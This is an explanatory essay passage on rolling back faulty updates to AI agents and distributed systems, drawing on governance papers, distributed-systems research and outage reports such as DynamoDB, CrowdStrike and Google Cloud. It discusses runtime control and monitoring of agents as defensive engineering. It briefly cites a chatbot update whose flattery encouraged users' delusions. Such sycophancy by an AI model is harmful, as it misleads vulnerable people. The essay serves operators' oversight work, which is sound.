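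An agent with access to email, bookings or payments can leave its operator in the same position on a smaller scale. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a control system that would sit between an agent and a company's other systems. One part, the reasoning plane, judges each step the agent tries to take. Four others enforce the decision on the network, identities and credentials, devices, and data. Besides allowing or refusing a step, the system could, for example, pause the agent, narrow its permissions or roll it back.

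Tallam's rollback starts with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state from just before an action takes effect outside the system. The control system can block an action until it takes effect, but afterwards it needs a compensating action, such as a refund. It therefore keeps a list of the agent's actions since the checkpoint that had outside effects. To roll back, it carries out the compensating action for each one, where one exists, and restores the checkpoint.

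The compensating actions normally have to run in reverse order. If the agent carried out actions *o₁*, *o₂* and *o₃*, the sequence that undoes them is:

**o₃⁻¹, then o₂⁻¹, then o₁⁻¹**

Here *o⁻¹* means the action that offsets *o*. Suppose the travel company's agent opened an account for a customer, booked a flight through it and charged her card. To undo this, it should refund the card, cancel the flight and then close the account. If it closed the account first, it might lose access to the booking. Database engineers have long used this approach, called the saga pattern, for long transactions that they can't hold open until every step has succeeded.

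Many actions can be only partly undone, or not at all. Cancelling a flight may incur a fee, and nobody can unsend an email. Tallam would have operators classify actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and require explicit authorisation for those that cannot be offset. It makes sense to decide beforehand, because after a non-compensable action an operator can do little except apologise or warn people.

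Reverting permissions can also remove the agent's ability to compensate for its earlier actions. If the faulty policy gave the agent access to a payment tool, restoring the earlier policy revokes that access and prevents the agent from issuing refunds. Tallam partly addresses this by treating permission for an action as permission to compensate for it later. But a rollback removes the clause that granted the original permission. An operator would need to issue the refunds before reverting the policy, or assign them to staff or to a separate process with its own credentials.

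Restoring a checkpoint also erases the agent's record of what it did after the checkpoint was saved. An agent that has sent a customer a confirmation could then find the confirmation still on its list and send it again. The list of completed actions must therefore survive the rollback. Tallam's design also saves each action with an idempotency token, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeated request.

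The travel company has to decide separately what to do with the agent's long-term memory. Wiping everything the agent saved under policy B would remove the 3,000 staff notes, but also 37,000 notes that customers may expect it to remember. Keeping everything would expose the staff notes. The company's best option is probably to move the staff notes where the agent can't access them before reinstating policy A. It can pick out those notes only because they were labelled under policy B.

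Where no such label exists, the operator could tag each memory with the policy version, much as AWS recommends storing the version of the data format with each record. The operator could then withhold everything from the faulty period until someone has checked it. The tags would not identify indirect effects, though. If the agent summarizes a note written under policy B after the rollback, the summary carries policy A's tag. To find it, the operator would also need a record of which notes the agent had used.

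Tallam acknowledges that rollback is the part of the design furthest ahead of existing agent software. Checkpoints take time and storage, and they take more as the amount of text the agent is working with grows. Concurrent agents are a harder problem. If one agent adds ten seats to an airline's inventory by mistake and another sells four of them, removing the ten leaves the airline four seats short. Tallam proposes checking for such conflicts but doesn't work out the details.

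Nobody has shown that the architecture's rollback works in practice. Tallam built and tested only the core of the policy engine, which judged requests correctly and within microseconds, and deferred testing the full system with working agents.

### How often a rollback works in simulation

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, did test rollbacks, on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill was a separate software module, and the researchers repeatedly offered the arm new versions of these modules, some with deliberate faults. A new version had to pass four compatibility checks:

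- **Interface:** the existing planning software can still call the module.
- **Policy:** the existing safety rules still cover what the module can do.
- **Behaviour:** the module doesn't cause many more retries, anomalies or rule violations than the old one.
- **Recovery:** if the module fails, the system can still roll back, use a fallback or stop safely.

The recovery check is the least familiar of these in ordinary software testing. Qin and colleagues illustrate it with an upgrade that makes a robot arm grip harder and skip the step in which it aligns itself before grasping. The arm succeeds more often, and each movement stays within the safety limits. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment step, so it no longer works after the upgrade.

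Versions that passed went through isolated tests and then a shadow stage like the one Uber uses for its filter. The system monitored the active version and could restore the previous one.

The main experiment simulated 6 rounds of upgrades and was repeated with 15 different random seeds. In the final round, 60% of activations were unsafe when the system installed every new version immediately, compared with none when it used the checks and stages. The system with checks and stages completed 67.4% of its tasks, against 72.9% with immediate installation and 65.5% for a system that never changed. The gap between the first two figures could be due to chance (p = 0.094), though the researchers think the checks and stages probably do reduce task completion modestly.

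The 60% is less precise than it looks. Its standard deviation across the seeds is 49 points, as it would be if every activation was unsafe in nine runs and none was in the other six. The figure probably reflects how often the researchers supplied a faulty version in the last round, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the risk of unchecked upgrades elsewhere. The cautious system's zero is more informative because that system faced faulty versions too. In a separate screening test, its initial checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions, and Qin and colleagues report that later stages caught the borderline cases that got through.

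The system may have rejected more good upgrades than the main result suggests. In another experiment, the paper reports a "false-accept rate" of 54 to 64% alongside 100% detection of faulty versions, but these figures contradict each other under the paper's own definitions. The accompanying text attributes the rate to stricter settings rejecting more versions, including some good ones. If it is really a false-rejection rate, the system rejected more than half of the good upgrades in that experiment.

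To test rollback, the researchers activated upgrades and then disturbed the arm with noisy sensors, delayed movements, unfamiliar object positions, or all three at once. The paper's abstract gives a rollback success rate of 79.8%, but its results section gives 79.6%, which matches 191 successes in 240 attempts. The rate varied little with the kind of disturbance, from 78% to 82%.

Qin and colleagues don't explain why the other 49 attempts failed. They list general ways in which a rollback can fail, including corrupted state, mismatched dependencies, a trigger that comes too late and the loss of conditions for stopping safely, but they don't count how often each occurred. Their estimates of what happens without individual parts of the system offer some clues:

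| Part removed | Rollbacks that restored safe operation |
|---|---|
| None | 79.6% |
| Shadow stage | 74.1% |
| Isolated tests | 66.7% |
| Recovery check | 58.3% |
| Monitoring after activation | 52.1% |
| Rollback itself | 4.2% |

The 4.2% is close to true by definition, since a system that can't roll back will rarely recover that way. The figures for the recovery check and for monitoring are more useful. They suggest that rollbacks often fail because the new version has broken something the rollback depends on, or because the system reacts too late. Those causes may also explain the failures in the full system, but that is a guess.

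All the figures in the table except the first were also calculated from the full system's records, which can't capture every way removing a part would change the arm's behaviour. Qin and colleagues say they reran two of the five reduced versions, the one without the shadow stage and the one without monitoring, and got results within two percentage points.

The researchers also designed the faults to violate the same four kinds of compatibility that the checks measure, so the checks had an advantage they wouldn't have against unforeseen faults. The simulator can return the arm to an earlier state instantly, but a real arm might be holding a glass when the system restores the old module, and it would still have to put the glass down.

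## Keeping many machines consistent during a rollback

A large AI service runs on thousands of machines, which usually revert one after another. Until the last one reverts, the service is in a mixed-version period, in which some machines apply the restored rule and others still apply the faulty one. Knight Capital's eight servers were in such a period when the market opened.

If a chatbot answers each question with one call to one machine, a growing share of answers simply comes from the restored rule. An agent may make many calls in one task, and each call may go to a different machine. If 90% of machines have reverted and a task makes ten independently routed calls, the chance that all ten meet the same rule is:

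**0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.35**

So about 65% of these tasks meet both rules, at a point when the rollback looks nearly finished. Longer tasks fare worse:

| Machines reverted | Ten-call tasks that meet only one rule | Fifty-call tasks that meet only one rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | Almost none |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If machines revert at a steady pace and tasks are short compared with the rollback, an average of 2/11 of ten-call tasks would encounter only one rule over the whole period. The rest, about 82%, would encounter both.

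Running the faulty and restored rules at the same time can do harm that neither would do alone. Suppose a travel company is rolling back a rule that makes its agent reject foreign cards. The restored rule makes the agent ask the customer to confirm the price when it gives a quote, while the faulty rule makes it ask at payment. If a machine with the faulty rule handles the quote and one with the restored rule handles the payment, the agent never asks. This happens in 9% of bookings (0.1 × 0.9) when 90% of machines have been reverted, and in 25% when half have.

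The operator can prevent this by pinning each task to one version, so that all its calls run under the same rule. Pinning doesn't reduce the number of calls that run under the faulty rule. With 90% of machines reverted, 1,000 ten-call tasks make about 1,000 such calls either way, but pinning concentrates them in about 100 tasks instead of spreading them over about 650. Pinning is better if a single faulty call can leak a customer's data, since fewer customers are at risk, but probably worse if the harm builds up with repetition, as it could with GPT-4o's flattery.

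Pinning also keeps the faulty rule in use for longer. If a task takes three hours, the operator must either interrupt it or keep the faulty version running for up to three hours after it stops receiving new tasks. One compromise is to send all new tasks to machines that have already reverted. Those machines would carry about 11% more traffic than usual if 90% of machines had reverted, but double if only 50% had, which might overload them.

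### Stamping each request with a version

Network engineers faced a similar problem with switches, the devices that pass packets of data through a network. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a network that must block remote logins by guests but allow them for students. Filter 1 handles guests' traffic and blocks remote logins, while filter 2 handles students' traffic and blocks nothing. To spread the load, the operator wants filter 2 to take over the guests' traffic and start blocking remote logins, and the students' traffic to move to filter 3.

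Changing the entry switch first lets guests reach filter 2 before it starts blocking, while changing filter 2 first blocks the students. A safe order exists, with a pause partway through for packets in transit, but it is tedious to find, and some changes have no safe order.

A two-phase update avoids the search. Entry switches stamp every packet with a version number, and the other switches apply only the rules that match the stamp. To move from version 1 to version 2, the operator takes these steps:

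1. Install the version 2 rules on the interior switches alongside the old ones. They have no effect yet, because no packet carries a 2.
2. Change the entry switches, one by one, to stamp incoming packets with a 2.
3. Wait until the last packet stamped 1 has left the network, then delete the old rules.

The machines then apply either only the old rules or only the new ones to each packet. Reitblatt and colleagues point out that this is better than switching every machine at the same instant, because packets already partway through the network would then be subject to both sets of rules.

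They also prove that any property of a single packet's path, such as "no guest's login gets through", holds throughout the update if it holds under both the old and the new rules. The theorem doesn't cover properties that involve several packets, such as their order of arrival.

Switches need extra space to hold both sets of rules, up to twice as many as usual. In emulated networks of 48 switches, a version that updated only the affected paths cut the largest overhead to between 9% and 66% for ordinary routing, but often saved little for traffic sent to whole groups. The last step is also harder than it sounds, because the basic method doesn't specify how to detect that the last old packet has left, as Sukapuram and Barua note in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*.

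The network research isn't about AI systems, but the method should work for them too. A gateway could stamp each incoming request with a policy version. The filters, prompt store and permission checks would hold both versions and apply the one on the stamp. For prompts and lists, a second copy takes almost no storage. For model weights, it could require twice the memory or twice the machines, so an operator may have the resources to use this method for every layer except the model.

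An agent session resembles what network engineers call a flow, a series of related packets that must all be handled the same way. Reitblatt and colleagues leave the old rule for a flow in place until no traffic has matched it for some time. They warn that if a rule covers too much traffic, new connections can keep it in force indefinitely. An agent session that stays open for weeks could similarly keep a faulty policy in force, so an operator would need to set a deadline for ending the session or moving it to the restored policy.

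The theorem protects only properties that both versions have. An operator rolls back because one version lacks a needed property, so the theorem does not protect that property during the rollback. Stamping a request prevents it from being handled by a mixture of versions, but the faulty rule still applies in full to any request stamped with the faulty version.

Some recent designs for governing agents include stamps of this kind. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) ties each decision to a policy version and its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the policy's content. The system applies the active policy to new requests, but auditors can replay an old request under the policy that applied at the time. Before activating a policy, staff can also list the test cases it would newly allow, deny or send for review. An operator could run the same comparison before restoring an old policy.

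Stamps work only within the operator's own systems. Agents increasingly call other companies' agents and tools through two shared protocols, A2A (Agent2Agent) and MCP (Model Context Protocol). According to *Anumati* (2026), neither protocol defines a versioned usage policy. If a company reverts the terms for using its agent, the protocol doesn't notify the agents calling it, which may keep storing or sharing data under the withdrawn terms.

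### When a reverted permission arrives late

Permissions need particular care because the order of events matters as well as the version. Google's engineers call a failure to respect that order the "new enemy" problem. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019) describe Zanzibar, the system that checks who may see what in Google's Drive, Photos, YouTube and other services. It keeps copies of more than two trillion access lists in data centres around the world, and a change takes time to reach every copy.

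In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks Charlie to add new material to it. Bob should never see the addition. But if his request goes to a server that hasn't yet received the removal, the server checks the old list and lets him read the new material.

A rollback can create the same situation. Suppose the travel company's new policy accidentally let its booking agent read a folder of customer disputes:

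| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.58 | A distant server copies the current permissions, which include the agent's access |
| 10.00 | The company reverts the policy, which removes that access |
| 10.02 | A manager who has heard that the problem is fixed saves a fraud report in the folder |
| 10.03 | The agent asks the distant server for the folder's contents |

The distant server still has the permissions from 9.58, so it gives the agent the fraud report. The manager saved the report there only because the company had reverted the policy, so the announcement of the rollback led directly to the leak.

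Zanzibar prevents this with a token that contains a timestamp, which Google calls a zookie. When someone saves new content, the service stores a token with it, and any later check must use permissions at least as recent as that token. The fraud report would carry a token from 10.02, so a server couldn't answer using permissions from 9.58. Any permissions recent enough to use would include the removal at 10.00.

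Google could instead have made every check use the latest permissions, but that would have required slow communication between continents. With tokens, Zanzibar answers most checks from nearby copies, and more than 95% take under 10 milliseconds.

The token on the fraud report wouldn't protect older files in the folder. A file saved on Monday carries Monday's token, so permissions from 9.58 are recent enough for checking it, and the agent could go on reading it until the distant server caught up. The company could prevent this by attaching the rollback's timestamp to every later check. Zanzibar can enforce that timestamp as a minimum, though more checks would then have to wait for fresh data.

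Approval procedures can cause much longer delays than networks do. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an identity-checking agent at a financial institution. The compliance team dropped an extra check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent kept applying it because nobody had yet approved the new document for the agent's use. Internal auditors eventually found the discrepancy, which the institution's monitoring had missed.

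In that case the outdated rule was too strict, so it mainly inconvenienced customers. If a team were withdrawing a dangerous permission, the same delay would leave the permission in force. The institution's remedy is to have staff handle the affected cases while a new version awaits approval, and this would work in either situation.

### An old rule under a new number

Machines that receive rules at different times need a way to tell which version is current. A common method is to number the versions and have each machine keep the highest-numbered one it has seen. This works well for new versions, but if someone restores an old version with its original number, machines that have already seen a higher number will ignore it.

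Suppose version 8 is faulty and the operator wants version 7 back. If the operator sends out version 7 again, machines that already have version 8 will reject it as out of date. The operator could force them to accept it, but a machine that was offline might later return with version 8, which would take precedence under the usual rule that the higher version number is kept. The operator should instead publish the content of version 7 as version 9. Every machine will then accept it as an update, even if the message arrives late.

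The new number also lets staff tell which decisions in the log came before the fault and which came after the rollback, since both would otherwise be labelled version 7. Staff need to distinguish them because the restored rule may be running with a newer model or a different set of tools.

A higher number can mislead software that uses it to infer what a policy contains. If version 8 introduced the travel company's "audience" field, a programmer might have written a check that relies on the field whenever the version is 8 or above. Version 9 would pass that check without having the field. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) makes the general point that the order of versions doesn't show whether they are compatible. Under its rules, an agent can reuse a permission only if the policy version is the same as when the agent received it. A rollback published as version 9 would therefore cancel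 every permission granted under version 8, which is what the operator wants. It would also cancel any left over from version 7, so the agent would have to request those again even though versions 7 and 9 have identical text.

An operator can easily record a version number that only goes up, which is good for establishing which rule is current, along with a hash, which is better for identifying what the rule contains.

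### How an old plan disabled DynamoDB

Version numbers help only if machines compare them at the right moment. Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon's DynamoDB database service became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region because an automated process had replaced a newer plan with an old one, though nobody had ordered a reversion.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened. DynamoDB's entry in DNS, the internet's address directory, has to point to working machines. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing those machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the latest plan into effect from separate data-centre zones.

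Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night, one Enactor passed the check and then ran into unusual delays. While it kept retrying, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect everywhere. The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional address and, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its own.

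Meanwhile, the second Enactor had begun a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The clean-up deleted the old plan that had just come back into force. This left the main address pointing to no machines and prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan.

The fault began at 11.48 p.m. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12.38 a.m. and had manually restored the records by 2.25. Some other AWS services took until the following afternoon to recover. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor automation worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

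Each Enactor used a transaction to change an address, so the change took effect completely or not at all. This prevented a mixture of two plans but still allowed an outdated plan to be applied in full. A safer design would compare the plans within the transaction, so that the directory accepted a plan only if it was newer than the one it was replacing at that moment.

The clean-up can also endanger deliberate rollbacks. If an operator restores an old policy under its old number, any routine that deletes versions by age could delete it. Publishing the policy under a new number would protect it, as would a rule that the clean-up never deletes a version still in use. Network engineers take this second precaution when they wait for the last old packet.

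### Agents that depend on one another

Agents that exchange messages present a further problem, because each agent's state depends on what the others have sent it. Suppose a service agent holds a one-time approval for a $500 refund and passes it to a payment agent. If the operator saves the service agent's state before the handover and the payment agent's state after it, both saved copies contain the approval, and restoring them would allow two refunds. If the operator saves the payment agent's state first and the service agent's after the handover, the approval might be in neither copy, and the customer would get no refund.

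Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, show the same error with a token passed between two processes. They compare recording the state of a whole system to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. One picture can't cover the sky, so several photographers take pictures at slightly different times, and the pictures must form a meaningful scene. A consistent snapshot never shows a message as received but not yet sent.

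Their solution uses a special message called a marker. Applied to agents, it works like this:

1. An agent saves its own state, then sends a marker to every agent it writes to before it sends anything else.
2. An agent that receives its first marker saves its own state before it reads any further messages from that sender.
3. If an agent has already saved its state, it also saves whatever arrives from a sender between that moment and the sender's marker. Those messages were in transit.

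If the service agent saves its state while it still holds the approval, it sends its marker before it sends the approval. The payment agent receives the marker first and saves its state without the approval, so the snapshot contains exactly one approval. The method assumes that messages arrive in the order the agent sent them, and doesn't require the agents to stop work.

Without this kind of coordination, restoring one agent can force others to roll back too. If a sender returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver has to return to a point before it received that message (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002, *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*).

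Suppose three agents save checkpoints at times of their own choosing. At 10.10 the operator returns a pricing agent to its 10.00 checkpoint:

| Message that the rollback cancels | Who must go back | To which checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing agent to planning agent, 10.05 | Planning agent | 9.50 |
| Planning agent to booking agent, 9.55 | Booking agent | 9.30 |
| Booking agent to pricing agent, 9.40 | Pricing agent, again | 9.20 |

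The operator meant to undo ten minutes of one agent's work but has undone between 20 and 50 minutes of every agent's work. If the pricing agent had also written to the planning agent between 9.20 and 9.50, that would trigger another round of rollbacks. Engineers call this the domino effect, and in the worst case it takes every process back to the start.

Coordinated checkpoints prevent the domino effect because a consistent set is always available. Another remedy is to log every message and unpredictable event, then replay them to bring a restored process back to where it was before the failure. Replay is less useful after a faulty rule than after a crash. A language model may answer differently each time, so an exact replay would have to reuse its logged answers, including those it gave under the faulty rule. Elnozahy and colleagues limit their survey to processes that stop when they fail,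 whereas an agent with a bad policy keeps working and sending messages. Its operator needs a consistent set of checkpoints that predates the fault, even if a much newer consistent set exists.

Restoring even a perfect set of checkpoints doesn't undo sent emails or payments. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) includes this limit in its adaptation of Chandy and Lamport's model to AI agents. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses part of the problem by restoring an agent's context together with its working environment, which is easier for files in a sandbox than for a bank's ledger. Rollback also seems to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found it was the least common of the capabilities examined. Most of the systems kept no record linking a bad memory to the decisions it had caused, so their operators couldn't work out which decisions to repair.

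### Machines that a reversion cannot reach

A rollback can also fail to reach some machines. In July 2024, many of the machines that needed a reverted file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed before they could download it.

CrowdStrike's software looks for attacks on customers' computers and regularly receives new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company released a faulty set of rules for Windows at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and reverted it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the faulty rules through. When a computer loaded them, the security software tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. The Hacker News' *CrowdStrike Explains Friday Incident Crashing Millions of Windows Devices* (2024) reported that millions of machines were affected.

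The reversion protected computers that came online after 05:27. For those already crashing, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart so that the computer might download the reverted file before crashing again. It recommended a cable instead of Wi-Fi because a cabled computer connects sooner. If that failed, someone had to start the computer in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand, which could also require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted.

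CrowdStrike at least made its restored version easy for machines to identify. A computer could hold both the faulty and restored files, and the software would use the one stamped 05:27 or later. In effect, CrowdStrike published the reversion as a newer version, so customers who received it didn't need to remove the faulty file first.

Recovery took far longer than 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows installations online had reached just over 97% of the pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the reversion. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the later figure is close to a full recovery.

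An AI agent on a laptop or a robot could become unreachable in a similar way without crashing. If a faulty filter blocked all network connections, it would also block the corrected filter. The operator can reduce this risk by giving updates a separate route that the agent's rules don't control, and by testing that route with the faulty filter still in force.

Customers could already choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's main software, but not of the detection rules, which went to all eligible computers at once. CrowdStrike has since promised to release those rules in stages and give customers more control over when they arrive. With staging, computers run different versions for longer, but a file like this one would have crashed only the first group, and the rest would not have needed a rollback.

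## When reverting causes new harm

A rollback can reach every machine, restore the version the operator chose and still leave people worse off. The old version may have a weakness that the operator has since fixed, or lack improvements that users rely on. An overload may continue after the fault that started it is gone. Users may also have grown used to the version the operator is removing.

### Old weaknesses return

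Suppose a company runs a filter that stops its chatbot from revealing other customers' details. Version 5 blocked a known way to bypass the filter. Version 8 refuses too many ordinary questions, so the company wants to revert. Going back to version 7 would solve the problem, but going back to version 4 would let people bypass the filter again.

A version floor, the oldest version a system will accept, prevents this. With the floor at 5, a machine will refuse version 4 whether an employee picks it by mistake or an attacker supplies it. Checking the company's digital signature wouldn't stop the attacker, because the company really did sign version 4.

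The Update Framework's *Security*, which sets out the principles of an open design for secure software updates, has a stricter rule: a machine should never accept files older than those it has already seen. This doesn't stop an attacker from holding a machine back by sending it the same version again and again, since the number never falls. The framework therefore makes trust expire unless someone renews it. The Update Framework's specification divides the job among four signed records:

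- **Root** lists the keys that machines should trust for the other records.
- **Targets** lists the approved files, with a hash and size for each.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version of every targets record, so an attacker can't combine records that never belonged together.
- **Timestamp** identifies the current snapshot, and an automated process signs it again at regular intervals.

An operator could keep a snapshot-like record of which versions of an AI system's prompt, filters, blocklist and permissions are approved for use together. Machines would then reject any unapproved combination, such as last month's policy with today's blocklist, an untested mixture that a rollback at Uber might produce.

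These checks work only if the software carries them out correctly. The vulnerability notice *CVE-2022-29173* (2022) describes gaps in the rollback checks of go-tuf, a version of the framework written in Go. The gaps could have let an attacker install older software with known weaknesses. An operator can test for this by offering a machine an outdated version and confirming that the machine refuses it.

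If the floor rises with every release, the operator can revert only by publishing old content under a new version number. Content from version 4 would then pass as easily as content from version 7. The strict floor blocks an attacker who can only reuse old signed files, but it doesn't prevent the operator from re-signing content that contains an old weakness.

One solution is to give each version a separate security level, which rises only when a version closes a known weakness:

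| Version | What changed | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (starting point) | 1 |
| 5 | Closed a known way round the filter | 2 |
| 6 | Clearer refusal messages | 2 |
| 7 | Support for Spanish | 2 |
| 8 | A faulty rule that refuses ordinary questions | 2 |

If machines require level 2, the company can bring back version 5, 6 or 7 under a new number, but not version 4. The release software should look up the level from the hash of the content, because an employee in a hurry could enter the wrong level.

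The choice is harder if version 8 also closed a second hole. Version 8 would then be at level 3, and once the company raised the floor to 3, it could not use any earlier version. It would have to repair version 8, or add the security fix to version 7 and test the result. The company could wait a few days before raising the floor, much as Amazon waits between its two deployments, but an attacker could meanwhile push machines back to version 7. A short wait seems reasonable if nobody outside the company knows about the hole, but if attackers already know, the company should probably raise the floor at once and accept that it can't revert.

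A floor can also be too high. The Update Framework describes an attack that inflates version numbers until machines reject every genuine update as out of date, and an operator could cause the same failure with a typing error. Requiring several people to sign a change to the floor reduces both risks. Expiry can also cause harm, because good records will expire if the operator's signing service fails for long enough. The framework can signal the problem to the operator's software, but it doesn't specify how that software should respond.

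Security levels suit filters and permissions better than models. An older model may be vulnerable to attacks that its successor learned to resist in training, and nobody has a complete list of those attacks. Before reverting to an older model, operators should run their newest attack tests on it, since the tests it passed at release may predate those attacks.

### Improvements disappear too

When OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it also withdrew what it described as candidate improvements involving memory and fresher data. Suppose an operator can score the daily benefit of an update's three changes at +4, +2 and −9, for a total of −3. Reverting the whole update brings the score back to 0, a gain of 3. Removing only the bad change brings it to +6, a gain of 9, but someone has to find that change and test the remaining two together.

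If reverting takes one day and removing the bad change takes ten, the totals over a month are:

| Response | Day 1 | Days 2 to 10 | Days 11 to 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert and stay on the old version | −3 | 0 a day | 0 a day | −3 |
| Keep the update until the repair is ready | −3 | −3 a day | +6 a day | +90 |
| Revert, then release the two good changes | −3 | 0 a day | +6 a day | +117 |

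The operator does best by reverting first and repairing afterwards. This scores 27 points more than leaving the update in place, so the operator should skip the rollback only if the disruption of switching back would lose more than 27 points. Permanent rollback ranks last because the operator never recovers the +6. But if the repair took more than about 20 days, leaving the faulty update running would be worse over the month than abandoning it.

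The sums are right only if each change has a fixed value, but changes can interact, as they may have in the GPT-4o update. If two changes are worth +2 each alone but −3 together, removing either one gains 5 points. An engineer who tested the removals one at a time would conclude that both changes were harmful, although neither does any harm alone. Testing every combination would reveal the interaction, but the number of combinations grows from eight for three changes to 1,024 for ten.

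A total can also hide a harm that no benefit should offset. If the good changes had been worth +6 and +4, the update would have scored +1 and looked like a success, even if the −9 came from a chatbot encouraging a few people's delusions.

Developers usually guard against this by releasing changes separately or by putting each behind a feature flag, a switch that turns one change on or off without replacing the rest of the software. This works for prompts, filters and defaults, but developers have to separate training changes before they train the final model.

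In June 2025, Google used a narrow switch of this kind, which it calls a red button, to turn off a piece of faulty code. It did so within 40 minutes, but one of its largest regions still took hours to recover.

### An overload that outlasts its cause

Ventrata's status page *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's report on an outage that affected the company. On 29 May, Google had added a feature to Service Control, which checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within quota. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a particular kind of policy could activate it.

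At about 10.45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control began crashing everywhere. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. They had the red button ready about 25 minutes in, and it had reached every region by 40 minutes.

Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google limited the number of new copies and sent some traffic to other databases. Full recovery there took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

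The copies lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes a program wait longer after each failed attempt and adds a random amount to each wait. If 10,000 programs all read a database in the same second, they may overwhelm it, but spread over five minutes they send about 33 requests a second. Google promised to check that its systems use this method and said it would put changes to critical software behind feature flags that are off by default.

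A trigger, such as a faulty release, can push a system into an overload that a feedback loop can sustain indefinitely after the trigger has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. Google doesn't use the term for its June outage, and its account doesn't establish whether the overload would have continued without help.

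Retries are the most common cause of the loop. Brooker (2021) explains in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* that when a queue builds up, answers arrive after the programs that requested them have stopped waiting. Those programs send their requests again, which keeps the queue long. The machines stay busy producing results that no program is still waiting for.

An AI service might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 700. A faulty filter halves its capacity, so requests time out and the programs that sent them retry up to twice. With up to three attempts per request, the service now receives as many as 2,100 a second. When the operator restores the old filter, capacity returns to 1,000, which is still less than half that peak load.

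Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which a system will always recover once the trigger has gone:

**safe load = normal capacity ÷ greatest possible amplification**

Here that is 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333 new requests a second. The service was running at 700, so it was vulnerable before anyone changed the filter. It wasn't certain to get stuck, since a short or mild fault might have ended before the retries built up. Once the service is stuck, the operator can free it by turning away more than half of new requests until the queue clears, or by stopping the retries, which brings the load back to 700.

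How long the fault lasts can decide the outcome. Huang and colleagues tested a database whose clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. They cut its processing power for a few seconds, restored it, and watched for 500 seconds in all:

| Processing power removed | For how long | Normal requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
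| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that didn't recover, attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second while successful ones fell to about 600. A difference of one second led to this outcome instead of a brief dip. The exact thresholds apply only to that database, but the experiment is a good reason to revert quickly. It also suggests that an operator who reverts late should be ready to reduce the load as well.

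Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers. Some operators rolled back a bad configuration as part of the recovery. The researchers had to infer the feedback loops from reports of uneven quality, and minor incidents rarely get a public report, so we can't tell from the study how often rollbacks run into metastable failures.

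A rollback can also start an overload. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second, behind a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of traffic. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. If a rollback restarts the cache and empties it, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle and responds too slowly to refill the cache. An operator can avoid this by restarting a few machines at a time and letting their caches fill before restarting more.

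In a related incident on 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter serving all of Google Cloud's Gemini models, and customers received overload errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). Engineers restored the previous configuration and added capacity. For customers who had paid for reserved capacity, most errors stopped at 6.00 a.m., 20 minutes earlier than for those who paid by use. Google doesn't say whether restoring the configuration would have been enough by itself.

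Limiting retries is the obvious precaution, but retries lower the error rate on an ordinary day, as Brooker points out, so a team that watches only that rate will be tempted to add more. Engineers can also draw the wrong lesson from an outage. After Amazon's SimpleDB database failed in 2014, its engineers decided that the servers should keep retrying instead of giving up. Huang and colleagues describe a similar failure in DynamoDB about a year later, in which storage servers kept retrying and caused a massive increase in load.

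Bronson and colleagues called protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem. More recently, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulators to predict when a service becomes vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. An operator could use such a model to choose how much traffic to admit after a rollback, though a test under realistic load would still be wise.

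### People have adapted to the new version

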